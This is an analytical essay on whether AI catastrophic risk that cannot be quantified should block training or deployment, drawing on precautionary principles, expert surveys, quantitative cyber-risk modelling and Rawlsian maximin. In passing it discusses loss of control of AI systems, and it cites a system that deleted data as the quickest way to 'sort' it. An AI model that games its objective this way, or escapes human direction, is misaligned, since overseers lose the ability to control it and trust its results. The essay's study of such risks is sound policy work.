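# Should AI risk that cannot be quantified count as intolerable?

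## What the rule says and what "unquantifiable" means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many researchers, and some leaders of the companies that build these systems, think a future one could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Regulators have begun to ask developers to assess that risk. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what a state-of-the-art assessment would involve, so nobody can say with much authority how likely such a catastrophe is.

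One response to a risk that cannot be quantified is to stop. Under the disqualification rule, an activity may not proceed if a catastrophe is credible and nobody can credibly show that its probability is below the tolerance limit. The activity could be training a system, running it inside a company or releasing it to the public. The rule is a strict version of the precautionary principles that environmental lawyers and philosophers have debated for decades, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

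### The parts of the rule

The rule applies only to a credible catastrophe, meaning a possible harm with enough scientific support to deserve a response, even if no one can attach a probability to it. Without this condition, any invented disaster would be enough to stop anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. This causes little trouble here, because a developer with good evidence that a catastrophe is almost impossible already has the bound on its probability that would satisfy the rule.

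A tolerance limit is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. Older industries have written limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies a harm and a unit of exposure. A limit of "0.1%" for AI is incomplete until someone defines what counts as a catastrophe and states whether the figure covers one model, one year or the whole future of the technology.

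AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards, rather than limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out outside conditions that affect the size of the risk. Anyone applying the disqualification rule to a frontier system today therefore has to supply the limit as well.

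The next part is the lack of a credible upper bound, which is a ceiling on the probability of harm that an assessor can defend, at a stated confidence, with evidence others can check. A best guess, however low, does not count as an upper bound.

If there is no such bound, the verdict is a prohibition, which the developer can lift by producing one. The most natural way to do this is as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for releasing a chatbot, the developer might claim that the model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, support the claim with test results, and then argue separately that the testers got the model to show everything it can do. That last step is hard, which is partly why the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin around risk thresholds.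 Ziosi and colleagues list what the margin has to allow for, including tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and people who get round the safeguards.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Unquantifiable" can describe several different states of knowledge. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that in 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently insisted on one of the distinctions between these states.

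Risk, in the technical sense, means that we know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Suppose a company runs a content filter on 100,000 recorded requests and the filter misses 40 harmful ones. The chance of a miss on the next request is about 0.04%, provided that it comes from the same sort of user as the recorded ones.

Under bounded uncertainty, we can defend a range of probabilities but nothing more precise. Sunstein gives the example of a catastrophic outcome with a probability between 1% and 5%. Ransomware might be an AI example. Criminals already attack small firms, so there are records to start from, and AI can help them harvest email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages. An analyst might be able to defend a range for the chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds, but have no good reason to prefer one value in that range to another.

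Under Knightian uncertainty, we can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein uses AI as one of his examples. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is a good candidate for Knightian uncertainty because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, analysts have no relevant historical data for it.

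Under ignorance, we cannot even list the possible outcomes. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails. Engineers cannot do this for frontier AI, which has general-purpose abilities and operates in open-ended environments. An example would be harm from an ability nobody thought to test for.

These categories blend into one another. Sunstein points out that a range of 1.99% to 2% is close to plain risk and a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. For the disqualification rule, the width of the range matters less than where its top falls. If the limit is 0.1%, a range of 0.0001% to 0.05% passes as long as the evidence for its top is good, even though it spans a factor of five hundred. A range of 1% to 5% spans only a factor of five, but it fails as an ordinary excessive risk because every value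 in it is over the limit. The rule adds something to an ordinary risk limit when the range straddles the limit, or when nobody can defend a range at all.

An upper bound on risk is hard to establish when the assessor may not know every way a system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor lists ten ways and shows that each has a probability of at most 0.005%. Together they come to at most 0.05%, well under the limit. That total doesn't cover anything missing from the list, so to bound the probability of catastrophe, the assessor also needs some argument about what the list leaves out.

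### What Rio, Wingspread and the World Charter ask for

Three texts come up repeatedly in arguments about precaution. Their wordings differ a good deal, but it is easy to cite them as if they supported the same claim.

Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A government that does nothing for some other reason, such as expense, does not violate it. Applied to AI, the principle would stop a government from refusing to require incident reports merely because scientists still disagree about the danger, but it would not oblige the government to ban anything. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, puts the Rio wording among the weak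 versions of precaution, to which he thinks no reasonable person could object.

The Wingspread statement concerns who bears the burden of proof. It came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and the Johnson Foundation. As published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), it calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and holds that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". But it does not specify what happens when the proponent fails to meet that burden. "Precautionary measures" could mean a ban or a warning label, and the participants also wanted all the alternatives examined. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004) distinguishes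 more generally between restricting an activity, which is direct action, and shifting the burden of proof, which is an indirect step that may or may not lead to a restriction.

Only the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) contains an explicit instruction to stop because of what we do not know. Paragraph 11(b) ends with "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This applies only to activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature", so uncertainty alone is not enough to forbid an activity; somebody must first judge that a significant risk is likely. For activities that merely "may disturb nature", the Charter requires a prior assessment and planning to minimise the harm. MacLeod misquotes paragraph 11(b) as "shall not proceed" and wrongly treats it as a call to end every activity whose hazards nobody fully understands.

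The disqualification rule combines Wingspread's burden of proof with the Charter's ban, but changes the terms of the ban. A credible catastrophe is enough to trigger it, whereas the Charter requires a likely and significant risk. A bound on the probability is enough to lift it, whereas the Charter requires full understanding, and engineers can often bound a component's failure rate without a complete theory of why it fails. The rule also drops the Charter's requirement that proponents show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Anyone who cites Rio to support a ban on an AI system therefore needs several further steps of argument, and even someone who cites the Charter must still justify the lower trigger.

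### A worked example

Suppose estimates of the chance that an AI project ends in catastrophe run from 0.01% to 20%, and the tolerance limit is 0.1%. The 0.01% is an assumption for this example, but the top of the range is realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports figures of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Both were talking about how AI turns out overall, so neither number transfers directly to a single project.

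A decision-maker who uses the midpoint gets about 10%, a hundred times the limit, and stops. But because the two ends differ by a factor of 2,000, one could reasonably use the geometric mean instead (multiply the ends and take the square root). That gives about 0.45%, which is still over the limit, but by a factor of four or five.

A decision-maker who uses the upper end of the range gets 20%, two hundred times the 0.1% limit, and stops. Someone who follows the disqualification rule asks whether anyone has shown that the probability is below 0.1%, finds that nobody has, and stops without picking a number from the range.

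The rule looks redundant on these figures because all three people do the same thing. They act differently when the estimates are lower. The table uses the ordinary midpoint, keeps the limit at 0.1%, and assumes that nobody has produced evidence for a bound.

| Range of estimates | Uses the midpoint | Uses the upper end | Follows the disqualification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 20% | about 10%: stop | 20%: stop | no bound: stop |
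| 0.001% to 0.15% | about 0.08%: proceed | 0.15%: stop | no bound: stop |
| 0.001% to 0.05% | about 0.03%: proceed | 0.05%: proceed | no bound: stop |

The bottom row shows how the disqualification rule differs from simply being pessimistic about the estimates. A range of estimates records what people think, so if ten forecasters all put the chance below 0.05% but none can give grounds an outsider could check, there is still no credible upper bound.

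The disqualification rule can also be more permissive than relying on the upper end of the estimates. If a developer produces a well-supported bound of 0.05% and one forecaster still says 20% without giving reasons, the rule can allow the project to go ahead, whereas relying on the upper end would stop it.

### "Too high" and "not shown to be low"

Saying that a risk is too high means that its probability exceeds the limit. This differs from saying that nobody has shown the risk to be low, which is a claim about the evidence and can be true of a perfectly safe system. For example, an inspector who closes a bridge because its inspection records are missing has not claimed that the bridge is weak.

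The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes guidance that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when "catastrophic risks are present". A developer can respond that nobody has shown such a risk is present. Under the disqualification rule this response fails, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

A person who follows the disqualification rule will block some harmless systems in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. MacLeod borrows two terms from statistics. A Type I error is calling something harmful when it is harmless, and a Type II error is calling it harmless when it is harmful. Blocking a harmless system is not strictly a Type I error, because the person has not called the system harmful, but the practical effect is similar.

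The rule also makes no difference to people who are already convinced that the danger is large. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe can reject the project by comparing 20% with 0.1%. The rule changes the decision for people who suspect that the true chance is tiny but cannot demonstrate it, because it requires them to stop too.

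## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

The disqualification rule matters most when nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with a limit. Many people have published estimates, so it isn't obvious that we are in that situation, but people disagree about whether those estimates have any basis.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

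Induction means reasoning from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by about 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) or lose control of it, which are the main things we are unsure about.

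Deduction means working out the probability from a theory. This more or less works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs as much as the brain. Even if they are right, we wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

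That leaves judgement, which forecasters usually support with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something as different as an AI catastrophe. They also show that a track record can fail to reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare events. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates the probability of every event below that threshold, sometimes by a factor of thousands. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one event in a hundred, and the scoring penalty on each is tiny. They calculate that showing the first forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

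This result makes it hard to apply a tolerance limit of 0.1%, because doing so requires distinguishing a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They discuss only the reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. The disqualification rule puts that burden on the developer, so under it the same doubts about forecasting support stopping development. If nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, the developer can't show that the risk is below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.

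### Estimating the steps separately

The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that extinction by AI is unprecedented only as a whole. He splits it into the development of AI more capable than humans, a failure to align that AI with human goals, and the extinction of a species displaced by something more capable. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, learned to delete the data because that was the quickest method. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson says a forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

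Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose we can only infer from the precedents that each of the three steps has a probability between 5% and 50%. The product then ranges from 0.0125% to 12.5%, a factor of a thousand, and the 0.1% limit lies well inside that range. These ranges are illustrative, but more facts about chess engines or invasive species seem unlikely to narrow the real ones much. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, so an assessor would have to add the others.

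*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, tries to deal with the uncertain inputs directly. Its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. But some inputs are uncertain over several orders of magnitude, so Bates thinks the average is misleading and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Even if that is right, it leaves open a large chance that the risk is higher, so 3% can't serve as an upper bound.

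Tokson's precedents therefore do more to show that the catastrophe is credible than how likely it is. That may be enough for him, since his main point is that regulators have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He wants them to require basic safety measures from AI developers on the same basis.

### Acting as if there were a probability

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, goes further and argues that policymakers can't avoid using probabilities. The argument starts from the economist Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event they might face. For example, someone may insist that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if she takes the subway to work anyway, she is acting as if that probability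 were negligible.

A second argument concerns betting. Suppose an official will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a major blackout this year, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.10 for a guaranteed $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The standard lesson is that her prices should obey the laws of probability, which here means adding up to $1.

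The official could avoid a guaranteed loss, without committing herself to any single probability, by refusing some bets. She could offer 10 cents for the first ticket and 60 cents for the second, and decline anything less favourable. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse bets, but points out that they still have to make decisions. The official must either allow the AI system or not, and leaving things as they are is one of her options.

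An official's decision to allow or refuse an AI system can imply a range for the probability she assigns to catastrophe, but it reveals little about the actual risk. Suppose a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the system does good, and the official weighs harms and benefits by their probabilities. She should then allow the system if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.1%. If she refuses, she acts as if the chance were higher, but her refusal is as consistent with 0.2% as with 20%. It is also consistent with her having no number in mind and following the disqualification rule. We learn only about her from her choice, so a credible upper bound on the chance of catastrophe requires evidence about the system.

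Phillips-Robins also considers an objection from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule conclude that under such uncertainty the most cautious policy and the boldest one are equally rational. Phillips-Robins answers that probabilities are unavoidable, so we should try to make better ones, and that precautionary instincts suffer from the same biases as guesses. How much this helps depends on whether evidence could improve the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is very little such evidence for extinction by AI.

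### How far the estimates disagree

Recent papers still rely on a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts hold this view. If he means this survey, his claim is true only at the top of that range.

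More recently, the organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted one of the survey's questions for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. The table also includes results from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people chosen for their forecasting skill) spent months trying to persuade each other.

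| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI by 2100 | median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI by 2100 | median 0.38%; middle half from about zero to 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | median 5%; mean 16.2% |
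| Harvard audience before the event, published 2026 | nearly the same question, with an added "unimpeded" | median in the 40–60% band; mean 50.5% |

The Harvard figures don't show that experts have become ten times more worried. The audience chose to attend an event about this subject, picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had improved considerably. The two older exercises have a different weakness, since they predate the systems now in use.

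Some individual researchers give higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, though the cited remark gives no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because his estimate is conditional, a forecaster who expects a slowdown could agree with him and still give a much lower overall figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly attributes the spread in estimates to different definitions of "doom" and different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to align and how institutions will respond.

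Clearer questions would remove some of this disagreement, but probably not most of it. Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same question, yet Narayanan and Kapoor note that the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

### How a risk model produces a number

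Engineers in nuclear power and aviation usually model how harm comes about and estimate each part of the model. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to do the same for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state.

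For example, their model of ransomware attacks on small businesses starts with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In this scenario, a moderately capable group breaks into a firm through software exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts its data, and demands payment. The model then multiplies four factors to estimate the expected annual loss: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack.

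To estimate the chance that the attack succeeds, the modellers break it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The steps include getting into the network and running malicious code there. The modellers assume that the attack fails if any step fails, so they multiply together the probability of each step given that the step before succeeded.

Next they estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using case studies and data from police, government agencies and security firms. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, the total would be $24 million.

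The hard part is estimating how much AI changes each factor. The team tied the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, which tests AI systems on hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests them on real software flaws. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

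Ten factors and five levels of difficulty meant 50 sets of estimates per expert for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a spread of possible annual losses in dollars.

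The estimated loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's output attributed these decreases to AI tools hindering skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also suspect a flaw in the procedure, because the model often produced narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

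The small-business scenario is the only one that both human experts and the language model estimated. Their estimates of probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound, so the two estimates of how much AI multiplies the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

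Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The exercise was still useful because it showed where the disagreement was, which a survey doesn't do when one person answers 1% and another 20%. But ransomware is a common crime with a known baseline, so estimates for less familiar risks probably won't be any tighter.

### Misuse and loss of control

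SaferAI also intends its method to cover loss of control, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and risks that it creates, such as a system going rogue. When AI makes an existing risk worse, modellers can start from the level of harm without AI and estimate the increase, but they have no such starting point for a rogue system.

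The parts of the ransomware model don't carry over easily to loss of control either. When the threat is the AI system itself, it isn't clear what would replace the number of attackers or the attempts per year. Benchmarks measure whether a system could do something harmful, but a risk model also needs the probability that it would. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why that probability is hard to estimate. Developers don't design a system's internal workings piece by piece, so they have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour, and it may behave differently outside the laboratory.

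The risk of AI misuse is harder to estimate for bioweapons than for ransomware, because there are few past biological attacks to learn from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their probability. But that bound is based on past conditions, and a new system that made such weapons much easier to build would undermine it.

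Ignorance is a problem for misuse and loss of control alike, because analysts may not have thought of the event that eventually happens. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, illustrate this with a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the size of one loss. To use the formula, an insurer needs a probability distribution for Z, which requires knowing something about what could go wrong.

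Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although nothing like it has happened. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed scenarios for AI catastrophes, and independent underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs. They would repeat this process many times, and each round would identify some events that nobody had imagined before. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, but they don't claim that it would ever identify every possible catastrophe.

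### Informing a decision or making it

Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk is the right standard in principle, because it concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold concerns only one of its causes. But they see practical problems with it, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates.

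Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use estimates to help choose its capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds, which it can test more reliably. If an estimate went over the risk limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would give estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

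The SaferAI work, published a year and a half later, doesn't yet justify that change. It provides a worked method for one area of misuse, with a warning not to rely on the exact results. Touzet and colleagues describe a future system in which regulators compare the output of risk models with preset limits. But they observe that nuclear power, aviation and the other industries they studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, and they think AI will need new, verifiable designs before anyone can give such guarantees.

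The disqualification rule is stricter than anything Koessler and colleagues would accept for now. They don't want a risk limit to be the sole basis for a decision while the estimates are this poor, so a company that couldn't estimate its risk would rely on capability tests instead and might still go ahead. Under the disqualification rule, it would have to stop unless those tests supported a credible upper bound on the risk. Both sides agree that the estimates are poor but disagree about what a company should do in the meantime, so better forecasting wouldn't settle the dispute.

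## The argument from maximin and Rawls's conditions

A company that can't estimate its risk still has to decide whether to go ahead. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. The one closest to the disqualification rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied maximin to environmental policy in a 2006 essay, illustrates it with two options. With A, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Getting shot is worse than a slap on the wrist, so maximin favours B. That seems sensible if you know nothing about the odds. But if A paid the $100 in all but one case in ten million, and B almost always led to the slap, A might be the better choice. Maximin would still favour B, because it doesn't depend on probabilities.

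### Why maximin fails as a general rule

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case in which maximin seems far too cautious. Higher numbers are better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome of option 1 is 6 and the worst outcome of option 2 is 5, so maximin favours option 1. Someone who follows it gives up eight points in the first scenario to gain one in the second. This looks like a bad trade unless the difference between 5 and 6 is especially important. For example, maximin would be good advice if the numbers were days of food and rescue would take six days.

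Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, discusses a more extreme case. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome is better. If n is a million, that means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls accepts that for a large enough n this choice is irrational.

Rawls wanted to know which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thought maximin was reasonable for that choice, but he also wrote that it "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He gave three conditions that make it plausible:

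1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any knowledge of them is "at best extremely insecure".
2. The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes under consideration are realistic. He thinks we should take precautions against the worst case when all four conditions hold, and he calls this the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Rawls says his three conditions work best in combination, and that the clearest case for maximin meets all three "to the highest degree". *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, which takes up Gardiner's principle for another new technology, also requires the conditions to hold together.

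*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule. It uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many practices, each suited to a different stage of dealing with a danger. The disqualification rule is a single rule, so defending it requires an argument like Gardiner's.

The disqualification rule already includes most of Gardiner's conditions, but not the second. It applies only to a credible catastrophe, which covers the third and fourth conditions, and only when nobody can credibly bound the probability, which is close to the first. Without anything like the second condition, the rule treats an AI system that might cure most diseases the same as one that might slightly improve spam filters. Anyone who uses Rawls's argument to defend the rule therefore has to show that the second condition holds for frontier AI.

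### Are the probabilities unreliable enough?

The first condition fits loss of control better than cybercrime, where analysts at least have records of past attacks. But people publish probabilities even for loss of control, so someone might object that the condition fails there as well.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that Gardiner's first condition should require only that probabilities are unclear, not that there are none. If we had no evidence about how likely an outcome was, we couldn't call it realistic, and the first and fourth conditions would contradict each other. In Hopster's example, scientists might put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%, but have little confidence in that range. On this reading, the first condition can still be met when AI researchers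 give poorly supported probabilities in a survey.

Rawls also distrusts weak probabilities because a fundamental decision has to be justified to others. A developer might be happy to act on its own guess that the risk is 0.01%, but most of the people whose lives depend on that guess had no part in making it and cannot check it.

### How much do the gains matter?

The second condition is the most contested. Frontier AI arguably meets it, because billions of people already live lives they value without more powerful AI. If a government refuses to allow the next system, they keep everything they have now, including the AI systems already in use. Gardiner makes a similar argument about climate change. He grants that stabilising emissions would be expensive in absolute terms, but says the costs look manageable, especially next to the damage that climate change might do. A defender of the disqualification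 rule could say that slower growth and later cures are also manageable next to extinction. And if the developer eventually produces a credible upper bound, many of the gains will only be delayed.

The objection is that many people don't find the present acceptable. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He makes the same point about genetically modified food, which could provide cheap nutrition to people living in extreme deprivation. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure has no satisfactory minimum to fall back on. Rawls's condition describes one chooser with one view of what is good, but a government has to choose for both that person and people who are doing well.

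Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticises the condition even within Rawls's own theory. Rawls describes a person's plan for life as a mosaic of smaller plans that she fulfils separately, rather than a single goal that she either reaches or misses. More resources would let her fulfil more of those plans, so it is hard to see why she wouldn't care about having more. The same goes for a society that wants to cure malaria, produce cheap energy and explore space.

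Sunstein also cites experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer on how people want to distribute goods and services. Most participants rejected both maximising the average and Rawls's principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. They preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. This preference is closer to the disqualification rule than to maximin, because the rule lets a developer that has met the tolerance limit pursue any benefits it likes. But the participants were dividing up goods, and they might think differently about a small chance of extinction.

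If we read the second condition literally, frontier AI probably fails it, because almost everyone cares about curing cancer, even people who are comfortable now.

The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a more promising reading of the condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he interprets it in terms of incommensurable values, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. You can care a great deal about curing cancer and still think that no number of cures would make up for the end of humanity. *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle* (Aldred 2012) interprets irreversible damage in similar terms, and *Justifying precautionary policies* (Aldred 2013) argues that a flexible combination of uncertainty and incommensurability can justify precaution.

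This helps the defender of the disqualification rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the tolerance limit. If no gain can outweigh extinction, why accept a 0.05% chance of it? Someone who allows a system at 0.05% and forbids it at 0.2% seems to think the gains are worth some risk. The defender can answer that almost everything we do carries a tiny risk of disaster, so a rule with no tolerance limit would forbid almost everything. That is true, but neither this point nor incommensurability determines where the limit should be. Aldred's reading also doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems about precautionary rules, which Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends to incommensurable values.

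### Which outcomes are unacceptable?

Human extinction meets the third condition if anything does. It is less clear whether smaller disasters do. Hopster mentions a proposal to define a catastrophe as an outcome in which millions of people could suffer severely, but says that whether a large loss of species should also count is a question for ethical debate. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week would be terrible, but we accept some risk of comparable harm from other technologies. Rawls's argument is therefore strongest for the worst harms, and it gives less support to applying the disqualification rule to every serious accident.

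The third condition also assumes that the fallback option has no such outcomes, and critics of precaution dispute this for AI.

### When is a threat realistic?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat from AI meets the Rio Declaration's threshold for precaution because so many leading experts are worried about it. It compares these experts to the small island states that called for precaution in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when scientists agreed less than they do now about whether humans were causing climate change.

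Expert alarm is evidence, but experts can be wrong together, especially if they have all read the same arguments. Hopster lists several things to check when deciding whether an outcome is a real possibility:

- whether we understand the mechanism that would produce it
- whether independent lines of evidence support it
- how much experts agree, and how good the basis for their agreement is
- whether we should expect surprises from the system in question
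- whether there are historical precedents

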